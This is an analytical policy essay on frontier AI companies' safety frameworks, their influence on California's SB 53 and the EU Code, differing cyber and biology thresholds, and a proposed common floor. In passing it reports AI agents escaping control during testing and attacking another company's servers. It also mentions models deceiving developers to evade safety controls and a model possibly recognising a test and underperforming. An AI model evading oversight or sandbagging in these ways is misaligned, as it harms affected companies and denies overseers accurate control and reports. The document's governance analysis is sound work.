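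OpenAI may have good reasons to keep its test questions secret, since a model can do well on questions it has seen in training. The company could still publish what it measures and the pass mark that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to reach.

### Did rivals copy the first frameworks?

Anthropic hoped its policy would start a "race to the top" among developers, and it credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. The timing is consistent with that claim, but also with other explanations. METR had proposed such policies to developers in general, so all three companies may have been acting on the same idea. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, only days before the Seoul summit, where companies promised governments that they would write such frameworks.

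The Seoul summit explains most of the later frameworks better than the example of earlier firms does. xAI published a draft in February 2025, when the Seoul commitments were due, but Gallagher describes it as largely placeholders. The fuller version came in August, six months late. This suggests that xAI was mainly trying to meet the deadline.

Comparing what the frameworks contain is a better test of whether firms copy each other than comparing their dates. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. They calculated that a company adopting the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54 per cent.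 If firms had been copying each other's best practices, most would be close to that figure. The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do, and another team might weight the criteria differently, but neither limitation easily explains why the median is only a third of that figure.

Firms seem to have copied the type of document, with its capability thresholds and if-then commitments, but very little of the precision. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. On this evidence, a firm that publishes a numerical target first has little reason to expect rivals to do the same.

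A firm that sets its own target first may leave other firms with less excuse for not doing the same. Stelling and colleagues argue that one company's commitment to a specific measure is evidence against claims that the measure is impractical or premature. For example, some other companies now use classifiers similar to Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons. They may have copied Anthropic or reached the same solution independently, but either way, it would now be difficult for a large developer to argue that such filters are unaffordable.

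### How company policies became law

Legislators borrowed more clearly than rival firms did. In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, an advanced AI bill that included third-party audits. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because the technology industry objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Wiener's second bill, SB 53, left out the audits. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

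SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework of the kind that Anthropic and others already had. The law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Before releasing a new model, these companies must also publish a report on its capabilities, limitations and safety assessment results.

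The law resembles the voluntary frameworks partly because they influenced it. Anthropic claims that the principles behind the frameworks helped to inform the law. Gallagher, who thinks the law inadequate, similarly says that legislators had to work with the industry's existing approach to get anything passed. That a company and its critic agree is better evidence of influence than the fact that the frameworks came first. Lobbying also played a part, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that it had weakened the law.

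New York's legislature passed its bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, more than three months before Newsom signed California's SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, but in New York it could have influenced only the final version, which the governor signed that December after negotiating changes. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws together because all of them deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

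The EU published its Code of Practice in July 2025, so it cannot have copied SB 53 either. Companies that sign the Code must give the EU's AI Office their own framework. They set their own risk tiers, which must be based on what a model can do and include at least one that the model has not reached. They must also explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

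That list appears to have influenced company policies in turn. OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, does not include an assessment of loss of control, according to a Midas Project analysis described in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). But the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to show how it meets regulatory requirements, covers the same four risks as the Code, including loss of control.

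Illinois's law, SB 315, adds audits, which California had dropped. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and reported the results honestly. This helps a firm with a demanding target prove to sceptics that it met the target. But as Gallagher points out, a company can easily pass an audit if the framework it wrote is undemanding.

Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code adopted any company's figures. The numbers in SB 53 determine only which developers the law covers and how much harm counts as a catastrophe. A firm that publishes a limit of five successful attacks per 1,000 attempts may influence the form of a future law, but nothing so far suggests that legislators would adopt that figure.

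### The legal cost of a precise promise

Once the law requires a firm to follow its own framework, a precise promise is riskier than a vague one. Suppose one developer promises that at most five of 1,000 test attacks will succeed, and another promises "robust safeguards". If six attacks succeed against the first developer's model and 50 against the second's, only the first developer has clearly broken its framework. SB 53 allows the attorney general to seek up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

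The first alleged breach involved unclear wording. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that under OpenAI's framework this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

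OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but said it had no definitive way to assess this and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found them unambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. If OpenAI had defined long-range autonomy by a test score, outsiders could have settled the dispute quickly, and OpenAI would have had much less room to defend itself.

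Google has similarly benefited from leaving a term in its framework undefined. The framework calls for new risk evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance", but Google had not defined "material". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. A gain of 53 points on one test looks material, but according to Gallagher, Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model still applied. It later added that it had carried out further evaluations and found the new version safe to launch.

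The next allegations against OpenAI concerned a more specific promise, made in its Frontier Governance Framework, to place each new model in one of three tiers for each of the four risks. Forlini reported in September 2026 that the safety reports for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra gave no tiers. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance and that the Preparedness Framework, under which it had assessed these models, remained the foundation of its approach. An outsider can check this allegation far more easily than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, by looking for the tiers in the reports. Neither set of allegations appears to have led to a fine.

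Fines of this size would hardly matter to OpenAI. Three maximum penalties would total $3 million, or about 0.0004 per cent of the $730 billion at which Gallagher values the company. OpenAI could lose much more if a court found that it had misled people about safety.

California is now seeking such a finding under older laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI gave the public misleading assurances that it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI,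 Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson said in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

The state still has to prove its claims, but the suit makes vague safety claims seem legally riskier than they do under SB 53 alone. A general assurance of robust monitoring can mislead people if the monitoring is poor, even if the assurance doesn't violate any framework. A company that publishes how often its monitoring misses an escaping agent is less exposed to the charge of misleading people, but it also gives critics a record of its failures.

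Some companies now keep their most detailed commitments out of the document that the law enforces. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, which remained voluntary, and says its risk tiers have no binding safeguards. OpenAI also has two documents. Fear of liability is a likely reason for this arrangement, but it cannot be the original reason for vague language, because Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in frameworks that companies wrote before the law took effect.

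If a law punishes firms for missing their own safety targets but does nothing to firms without targets, company lawyers have an obvious reason to advise against setting them. A legislature could change that advice by requiring every large developer to state measurable targets for the same list of risks. It could also reduce the penalty for developers that promptly report missing their targets.

### Do voluntary targets weaken demand for regulation?

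If voters and officials believe an industry is already dealing with a danger, they may see less need for a law, even when the industry's measures are weak. A firm that sets its own targets could therefore make the public less safe in the long run, whether or not it intends to.

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials, three groups that press for environmental regulation. In all three groups, relatively modest voluntary programmes by companies reduced demand for stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

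These experiments concerned environmental policy, and people's answers in a study may differ from how they respond to an actual bill. If the results carry over to AI, a single developer setting its own target should weaken demand for regulation less than a modest industry-wide pledge would. In that case, the Seoul commitments would be a greater concern than Anthropic's original policy.

Companies' voluntary safety frameworks may have pre-empted some AI regulation, but the history doesn't establish that they did. California dropped third-party audits between its first bill and its second, after companies had begun publishing frameworks, but the veto and the lobbying are enough to explain the change. Anthropic says that governments have acted slowly on AI safety, and blames a political climate that favours competitiveness and economic growth. In March 2026 the White House recommended overriding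 state AI laws without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks.

Voluntary frameworks did not prevent regulation. Three states have passed laws since the first frameworks appeared, and in September 2026 Newsom gave a group of experts two months to recommend ways of strengthening California's AI safety laws, as Fladgate reported. The frameworks may have made regulation milder, because legislators could pass a law that mostly required companies to do what they were already doing, but nobody can observe the law California would have passed without them.

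### Early practice as evidence for better rules

Supporters of early targets reply that legislators with no experience would probably write a bad law. Ziosi and colleagues present SB 53 as a way to gain that experience. Developers, who hold much of the technical expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. The argument is reasonable, even though it suits Anthropic and OpenAI, which some of the report's contributors have since joined.

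Anthropic's record partly supports the view that legislators can learn from targets firms set first. When the company wrote its policy in 2023, it did not know whether it could run the ASL-3 safeguards at a reasonable cost, and it did not foresee how ambiguous its biology results would be. A law passed that year might have required safeguards only once tests proved a model dangerous, and developers could have used ambiguous results as a reason to do nothing. A legislator who knows what happened to Anthropic can put the burden of proof on the developer instead.

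A firm's own targets can help shape shared standards only if the resulting evidence reaches the people who write the rules. In its complaint, California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to provide detailed information about the incidents. The state says it received public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages in response to its subpoenas. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and has published detailed technical and independent reports. If the state's account is right, regulators can end up learning very little from a developer's failures even after issuing subpoenas.

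SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, but defines them narrowly. According to National Law Review's summary, they include unauthorised access to a model's weights, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model's use of deception to get round its developer's safety controls. An agent that breaks into another company's servers without deceiving its developer or injuring anyone may not count.

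After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI, which had opposed California's legislation in 2024, asked the state to strengthen SB 53. It wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. The proposals came from an attack on another company, and a regulator could have learned the same lesson from it even if OpenAI had never published a framework. They would require developers to monitor and secure their models but would not set a level of safety that those measures must achieve.

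## When every firm measures differently, and how a common floor could be derived

Even if every frontier developer published a safety level and met it, outsiders would struggle to tell which model was safer, because each developer would use its own definition of danger and its own tests. In cybersecurity, for example, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all test their models but have very different rules for interpreting the results.

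### Three cyber policies side by side

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two cyber thresholds, High and Critical, by what a model can do. A model reaches High if it removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

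Google DeepMind defines its threshold by consequences. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the three companies' wording and quotes Google DeepMind's September 2025 version, under which a model reaches the threshold if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". To apply the rule, the company has to estimate how much damage attackers would do with the model and how much they would have done without generative AI. The April 2026 update of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* added a lower tier of warning levels for weapons of mass destruction and for AI research, but not for cyberattacks.

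Anthropic used to list automated cyberattacks in its policy as a possible serious risk, while acknowledging that the exact threshold and the right safeguards were unclear. It dropped the category in February 2026 without settling either question. The July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic still tests its models' cyber abilities, and it deals with legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate documents.

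| Company | Cyber thresholds in its main policy | What the company has to judge | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High and Critical | What the model can do | No baseline stated |
| Google DeepMind | One critical level | How much harm the model would add | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic | None | Nothing specified | Nothing specified |

Even OpenAI's two documents differ slightly. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the third cyber tier repeats the other document's definition of Critical almost word for word, but the second tier adds a requirement to the definition of High, that the model give substantial help to "small organizations". OpenAI calls the tiers measurable thresholds, yet it defines them with descriptions and examples rather than scores.

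### How one model gets two answers

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days later. Both models had attempted a long attack on a simulated company network, a test the UK's AI Security Institute uses to track frontier models' progress. Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two.

OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and started an access programme for trusted users. Anterola and colleagues judge that Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High, but that model triggered no requirements under Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold. Anthropic could still restrict the model, but outsiders had no published rule they could use to check the restrictions or to object if the company lifted them.

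Two companies that both have thresholds can also disagree. Suppose a model can automate an entire ransomware attack, but the gangs that run such attacks are limited by how quickly they can launder the ransoms, not by a lack of skill. The model is High under OpenAI's rule because of what it can do, but it might fall short of Google DeepMind's threshold because the gangs would not do much more damage with it.

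In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that its model Astra was Critical, the top level of its scale. Neither of the other two policies has an equivalent level, so OpenAI has no other firm to compare itself with there. OpenAI's level may also change, since the company is rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training After Hugging Face*.

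These differences can mislead buyers. A hospital comparing two models might see that one is rated High for cyber risk and the other has no rating. The unrated model looks safer, but its developer may not issue ratings.

An auditor can check whether each company followed its own rules, but not whether two companies that both passed are equally safe, especially when they rely on private tests. This hurts the stricter company most, because it pays for stronger safeguards but can't prove they are stronger, while a competitor with a weaker threshold can claim to have kept a similar promise. Anterola and colleagues worry that stricter companies will then be pressured to match the weaker ones.

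The companies also disagree on which dangers to cover. According to a comparison in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Amazon's framework covers weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, while Cohere's includes harm from ordinary, non-malicious use.

### What copying can and cannot fix

More copying between companies would help, but only up to a point. The median score is 18 per cent, and a company that adopted every best existing commitment could reach 54 per cent. Stelling and colleagues break down both scores.

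| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best existing commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Companies could improve their governance a great deal by copying existing practices. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, although both are ordinary practice in banks. Copying would help least with analysing and evaluating risks, which includes setting measurable targets.

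Stelling and colleagues looked for a stated limit on risk and for pairs of indicators that connect the limit to action, one measuring how dangerous a model is and the other how well the safeguards work. For example, a company might promise that once a model completes a simulated attack, its filters will stop 99.5 per cent of attempts to misuse it. Companies did badly on the limit, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance has precedents in other industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risks may not exist yet.

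The scores record only whether a commitment is present, regardless of its quality, so even 39 per cent may be too high. If no company has a satisfactory way of measuring risk, someone has to develop one before others can copy it.

### How banks measured the same loans

Banking regulators faced a similar problem and measured its size. A bank must fund part of its assets with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. Riskier assets require more capital. Large banks may estimate the risk with their own models if their supervisors approve, which gives them a reason to prefer models that produce low estimates.

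In 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international banking rules, published a study in which banks assessed identical portfolios. For a diversified set of trading positions, the highest capital requirement was more than double the lowest. Part of the gap arose because national supervisors scaled up the banks' results by different amounts.

Thirty-two large banks assessed the risk of lending to the same governments, companies and other banks. They mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky each one was. These differences could move some banks' capital ratios by as much as two percentage points in either direction from a 10 per cent benchmark. In the extreme case, two banks with the same loans and the same capital could have reported ratios of 8 and 12 per cent, though most banks were closer together than that.

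AI developers may be in the same position. They would probably agree that Mythos Preview was better at attacking networks than GPT-5.5, but disagree about how good a model has to be before it needs stronger safeguards.

The committee let banks keep their models but limited how much those models could lower the capital they had to hold. Under a rule agreed in December 2017, a bank's risk-weighted assets, the total that determines its capital requirement, cannot fall below 72.5 per cent of the figure from the committee's standard formula. If the formula gives €100 billion, a bank whose model gives €60 billion has to use €72.5 billion, while a bank whose model gives €80 billion uses its own figure. Banks with very safe mortgages complained, with some reason, that a crude formula would make them hold capital against risks they did not have.

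AI has no standard formula to attach such a floor to. It also lacks an equivalent of the default data that eventually show banks whether a risk model was too optimistic. But the test portfolios would be easy to imitate. Someone could give each developer's safety team the same test results for one AI model and ask whether it crosses the company's threshold. Because the evidence would be identical, any difference in the answers would have to come from the companies' rules or how they interpret them.

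### From expected harm to a share of public access

Anterola and colleagues try to supply the missing calculation. They want a common floor, meaning a minimum threshold with a shared way of measuring it, which any company could exceed. For misuse of AI they start from expected harm, and they divide cybercrime into ten types, from phishing to attacks on national infrastructure. For each type they calculate

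added harm = (attempts × chance of success × damage per success, with AI) − (the same product without AI)

and add up the ten results. They then multiply by an exposure factor that depends on who can use the model. The factor is 1 if anyone can use it through the developer's service and 2 if the developer publishes the weights, since users can then remove the safeguards.

Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti estimate that harm without AI totals $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They combined surveys of crime victims in Britain and the United States with data on security spending. Americans reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, but many victims never report a crime, and that figure covers one country's complaints.

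Phishing shows how the calculation works. Anterola and colleagues assume 80 million attempts a year without AI, of which 10 per cent succeed and cost $10,000 each, or $80 billion in total. They assume that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add 16 million attempts, of which 12 per cent would succeed, causing $19.2 billion of added harm. This estimate applies the higher success rate only to the extra attempts. If the original 80 million also succeeded 12 per cent of the time, the added harm would be $16 billion higher.

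Across all ten types, public access to such a model adds $67.9 billion in damage a year. Anterola and colleagues compare this with $1 billion, the damage that counts as a catastrophe under California's SB 53. To stay below that threshold, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent (1 ÷ 67.9) of what public access would allow.

The choice of $1 billion is debatable. SB 53 applies it to a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is one year's total, mostly from small frauds. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use the figure only as an order of magnitude. A company that met the 1.5 per cent target could not claim to have met a legal standard.

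The table shows their estimates of the harm each form of release would add, in billions of dollars a year, under low, central and high estimates of cybercrime without AI.

| Who can use the model | If cybercrime costs $100 billion | If $500 billion | If $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with published weights | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| Anyone, through the developer's service | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
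| Anyone, with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| Vetted customers | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| The developer's own staff | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 |

### Which of the inputs are guesses

Anterola and colleagues say openly that they chose most of the figures themselves. The exceptions are the $500 billion total, which has outside evidence behind it, and the success rate for attacks on large companies, which comes from the simulated network. They chose how to divide the $500 billion among the ten types of crime, how many attempts AI would add, the other success rates and the exposure factors. They picked the figures for the ten types so that they would add up to $500 billion.

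The 1.5 per cent figure is therefore much less precise than it looks. It becomes about 7 per cent with the low estimate of cybercrime and about 0.7 per cent with the high estimate, even if none of the other guesses change.

The guesses matter most for vetted customers. The paper assumes that safety filters remove less than half of the harm from public access, while vetting removes more than 99 per cent. Nobody has measured either effect. If vetting were about three times less effective than assumed, the central estimate for vetted customers would pass $1 billion. The paper treats these numbers as targets for auditors to check, not as evidence that vetting is good enough.

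They also have two estimates of how often a model like Mythos Preview would succeed in attacking a large company. The simulated network gives 60 per cent. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack, using figures mostly from a study of ransomware, gives 8.4 per cent. Their harm calculation uses the higher estimate. With the lower one, added harm from attacks on large companies would fall from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

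The calculation also leaves out defence, although companies use AI to find and repair flaws. Anterola and colleagues tested a case in which better defences prevented 75 per cent of the added low-skill crime. Public access would still add $30.7 billion a year, so their conclusion that it would add more than $1 billion holds up fairly well under their own assumptions.

A more serious weakness is that most of the total doesn't depend on the model's test results. About 73 per cent of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, basic malware and similar crimes, which the simulated network doesn't test. A model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year. If the limit were $1 billion, the calculation would rule out public access to that model too. It therefore gives no reason to start stronger safeguards with the first model that completes the attack.

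### The first completed attack

Anterola and colleagues nevertheless set their floor at the first time a model completes the simulated attack. They argue that this floor doesn't depend on the dollar figures. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack, so they say the first success marks a real change in ability, and companies would find "none or some" harder to dispute than a limit such as 5 per cent. They also propose higher thresholds for finding new software flaws and for breaking into well-defended systems without help.

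The floor requires stronger safeguards once a model completes the entire attack at least some of the time, within a budget of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and with the same supporting software for every model. Fixing the budget is important because raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails the test might therefore succeed for a criminal who uses more tokens.

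As further support, Anterola and colleagues say that the first completions came when OpenAI and the AI Security Institute independently saw a meaningful threshold. But OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026, and that model completed none of its ten attempts, so the proposed floor would have required nothing at that point. A minimum can be looser than a careful company's own rule, but this one follows OpenAI's practice less closely than the paper suggests.

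### Does the rule guard against a lucky run?

Anterola and colleagues did not want the floor to depend on a single lucky success, so they state it using a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard way to find the range of true success rates that fits an observed result. The floor applies if the lower end of this range is above zero.

Unfortunately, a single success is always enough. The lower end of a 95 per cent interval is the true success rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur 2.5 per cent of the time. For one success in *n* attempts, that is the value of *p* that solves

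1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.025

With ten attempts, *p* is about 0.0025, and with 1,000 attempts it is about 0.000025. Both are above zero, so the floor applies in both cases. The lower end is exactly zero only if the model never succeeds. No statistical method could change this, because a model that has genuinely succeeded once cannot have a success rate of zero.

In practice, the rule is "any success counts", so the number of attempts matters a great deal. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 99 per cent chance in 100. A company that wanted to stay below the floor could run fewer tests. Anterola and colleagues would make companies fix the number of attempts in advance, but they don't propose a number.

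To guard against luck, the rule would have to compare the lower end of the confidence interval with a number above zero. If that number were 5 per cent, a model would need three successes in ten attempts. Mythos Preview, with six, would still pass the threshold, but GPT-5.5, with two, would not, because its lower end is about 2.5 per cent. The floor would then miss one of the two models used to illustrate it.

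Another option is to use the upper end of the confidence interval, which would require the developer to show that the true success rate is low. Ten failures in a row are consistent with a true rate as high as 31 per cent. The paper lists the rate for models with no successes in ten attempts as below 5 per cent, but ten attempts are too few to establish that. A developer would need 72 failures in a row to bring the upper end below 5 per cent.

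An "any success counts" rule is good enough for an alarm that only leads to more testing. But if staying below the floor lets a company release a model without stronger safeguards, the company should have to run the 72 attempts.

### Why biology has no floor yet

The companies' wording is more similar for biological weapons than for cyber, but they have less to measure. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have a lower threshold for models that would help people with limited expertise or resources produce known weapons. Anterola and colleagues applied the same expected-harm method to biological weapons and concluded that they could not derive a floor from it.

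Cybercrime happens constantly, so researchers can compare their estimates with what criminals do. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no usable historical record for any of the three parts of the formula. Experts can estimate how likely a hypothetical group is to succeed at each stage, but nobody can check those estimates against real cases.

There is also no biological equivalent of the simulated network. A suitable test would need to cover every stage of an attack, leave room for models to improve, and produce results that people outside one company had confirmed. No existing test meets all three conditions. Written tests mostly cover planning and knowledge rather than the practical stages. Those stages are probably harder for an attacker, and AI's effect on them is much less clear.

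Anthropic has run trials that come closer to covering a whole project. People with help from Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as people without it. For Opus 4.5 the figure was 1.97, just under the 2.0 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning level. The next model, Opus 4.6, appeared slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and were reported without confidence intervals, so the rise and the fall could both be due to chance. Opus 4.6 may also have recognised the test and helped less than it could.

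Anterola and colleagues instead describe how a common floor could be set if the evidence existed. Experts would estimate how much a model improves an attacker's chances at the hardest practical stages. A simulation would combine their estimates, and the floor would apply if the overall improvement passed a set level, such as a doubling, even after allowing for uncertainty. Until someone collects those estimates, companies can at most agree on wording, which sometimes changes. Anthropic found that its threshold for novel weapons, read literally, already covered many existing models, and later rewrote it.

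### A floor made from the companies' own promises

A third method is to take the thresholds that companies have already accepted and find the least demanding one. Anterola and colleagues use it for automated AI research, where the worry is that AI systems could speed up AI development so much that safety work can't keep up.

In the versions compared, Anthropic's threshold was a doubling of the normal rate of progress, measured over a year, and OpenAI's was five times the 2024 rate for "several months". If "several months" means three, both add one normal year of progress, because five times the normal rate for three months produces fifteen months' progress, twelve more than usual. Google DeepMind's threshold, "substantially accelerating" progress, is vague enough to fit either. The proposed floor is five times the normal rate for at least three months.

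This approach has been tried on Mythos Preview. On an index that combines many tests, Anthropic's best score rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, or about 44 points a year. The earlier trend, based on two older models, was about 16 points a year. Progress was about 2.7 times as fast as before, well short of five times.

This method needs no estimate of harm, and the companies can hardly call the result unreasonable. But the floor can be no stricter than the weakest promise. A company could progress at four times the normal rate for a whole year, far more than Anthropic's doubling, without reaching the common floor. The promises also change. The July version of Anthropic's policy compares progress with both the expected rate and the fastest extended period so far, which makes the threshold harder to reach than the one in the paper.

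### The case for letting firms differ

Some of the disagreement between companies is useful. GPT-5.3-Codex never completed the simulated attack, yet OpenAI treated it as High. Either OpenAI was too cautious or the simulation missed something that OpenAI's staff had noticed. Researchers can investigate which it was because OpenAI used more than one kind of evidence, and they would have had no reason to if every developer had relied on the simulation alone.

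A common measure can also spread a mistake to every firm that uses it. European rules let banks treat euro-area government debt as risk-free and hold no capital against it. In 2012, private investors in Greek government bonds, including banks, had to accept losses of more than half the bonds' face value. Banks with more pessimistic estimates of their own could have held more capital, but the rules gave them no reason to.

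AI tests also go out of date quickly. Cybench, a set of hacking exercises from 2024, would once have been a sensible choice for a common cyber threshold. The best models now solve about 93 per cent of it, so Anterola and colleagues rejected it. Developers could make a new common test obsolete even faster by training their models on similar problems.

These are good arguments against a single compulsory test, but weaker ones against a common floor, which leaves companies free to run other tests and set stricter limits. People also learn little from a variety of tests if they can't compare the results. Three companies, each with its own private test and definition of danger, could disagree for years without finding out who was right.

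Companies could adopt a common test before they agree on a limit. Each could run the same simulated attack, with the same budget and number of attempts, and publish the number of successes next to the results of its own tests. Buyers could then have seen in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the stronger attacker, whatever labels the two companies used in their policies. The results would also provide the evidence needed to choose a limit, and to replace the test once most models pass it.

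## What waiting for a shared standard costs and saves

A few developers could start publishing results from the same simulated attack within weeks. A shared standard takes much longer, because a larger group has to agree on the test, the limit and the wording. A firm that waits for one saves money and avoids committing to the wrong measure, but in the meantime the public goes without whatever protection the firm's own target would have provided.

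### How a committee makes a formal standard

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) describes international standards as consensus documents that a recognised body approves and then reviews every few years. They encode practices that industries have developed over decades, while frontier developers have had about three years to develop theirs, counting from Anthropic's first framework in September 2023.

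The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is made up of national standards bodies, such as Britain's BSI, and companies take part by sending experts through these bodies. An ISO standard normally goes through six stages.

| Stage | What happens | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Members of the relevant committee vote on whether to start | 12 weeks |
| Preparation | A working group of experts writes a draft | No fixed length |
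| Committee | Committee members comment, sometimes in several rounds | 8 to 16 weeks a round |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks, after about 8 weeks for translation |
| Approval | National bodies hold a final yes-or-no vote | 8 weeks |
| Publication | Editors correct and publish the text | A few weeks |

With a single short round of comments, the voting, commenting and translation periods add up to 48 weeks, or about 11 months, not counting time spent drafting. ISO estimates that a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication.

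The voting rules explain some of this. At the enquiry stage, a draft needs support from two-thirds of the committee's participating members, and it fails if more than a quarter of all votes are against it. A working group therefore has good reason to spend months winning over a few objectors. ISO can also publish a technical specification, which only the committee has to approve. This is quicker, but regulators and customers give less weight to a document that fewer countries have agreed to.

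### The EU's late AI standards

The European Union's AI Act shows how far a timetable for standards can slip. The Act imposes duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, but describes many of these duties in general terms. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. A company that follows a standard accepted by the European Commission is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act.

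In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards by 30 April 2025 on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. They missed the deadline. The first draft, on quality management, went out for public enquiry in October 2025. That month the two bodies agreed to let delayed drafts skip the final vote if they passed the enquiry, and aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026. If they met that target, work planned to take 23 months would have taken about three and a half years.

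The committee had a hard job because it started before legislators had settled the text of the Act and couldn't simply adopt ISO's existing work on risk management. That work mostly concerns risks to the organisation using the standard, while the Act concerns risks to other people's health, safety and rights.

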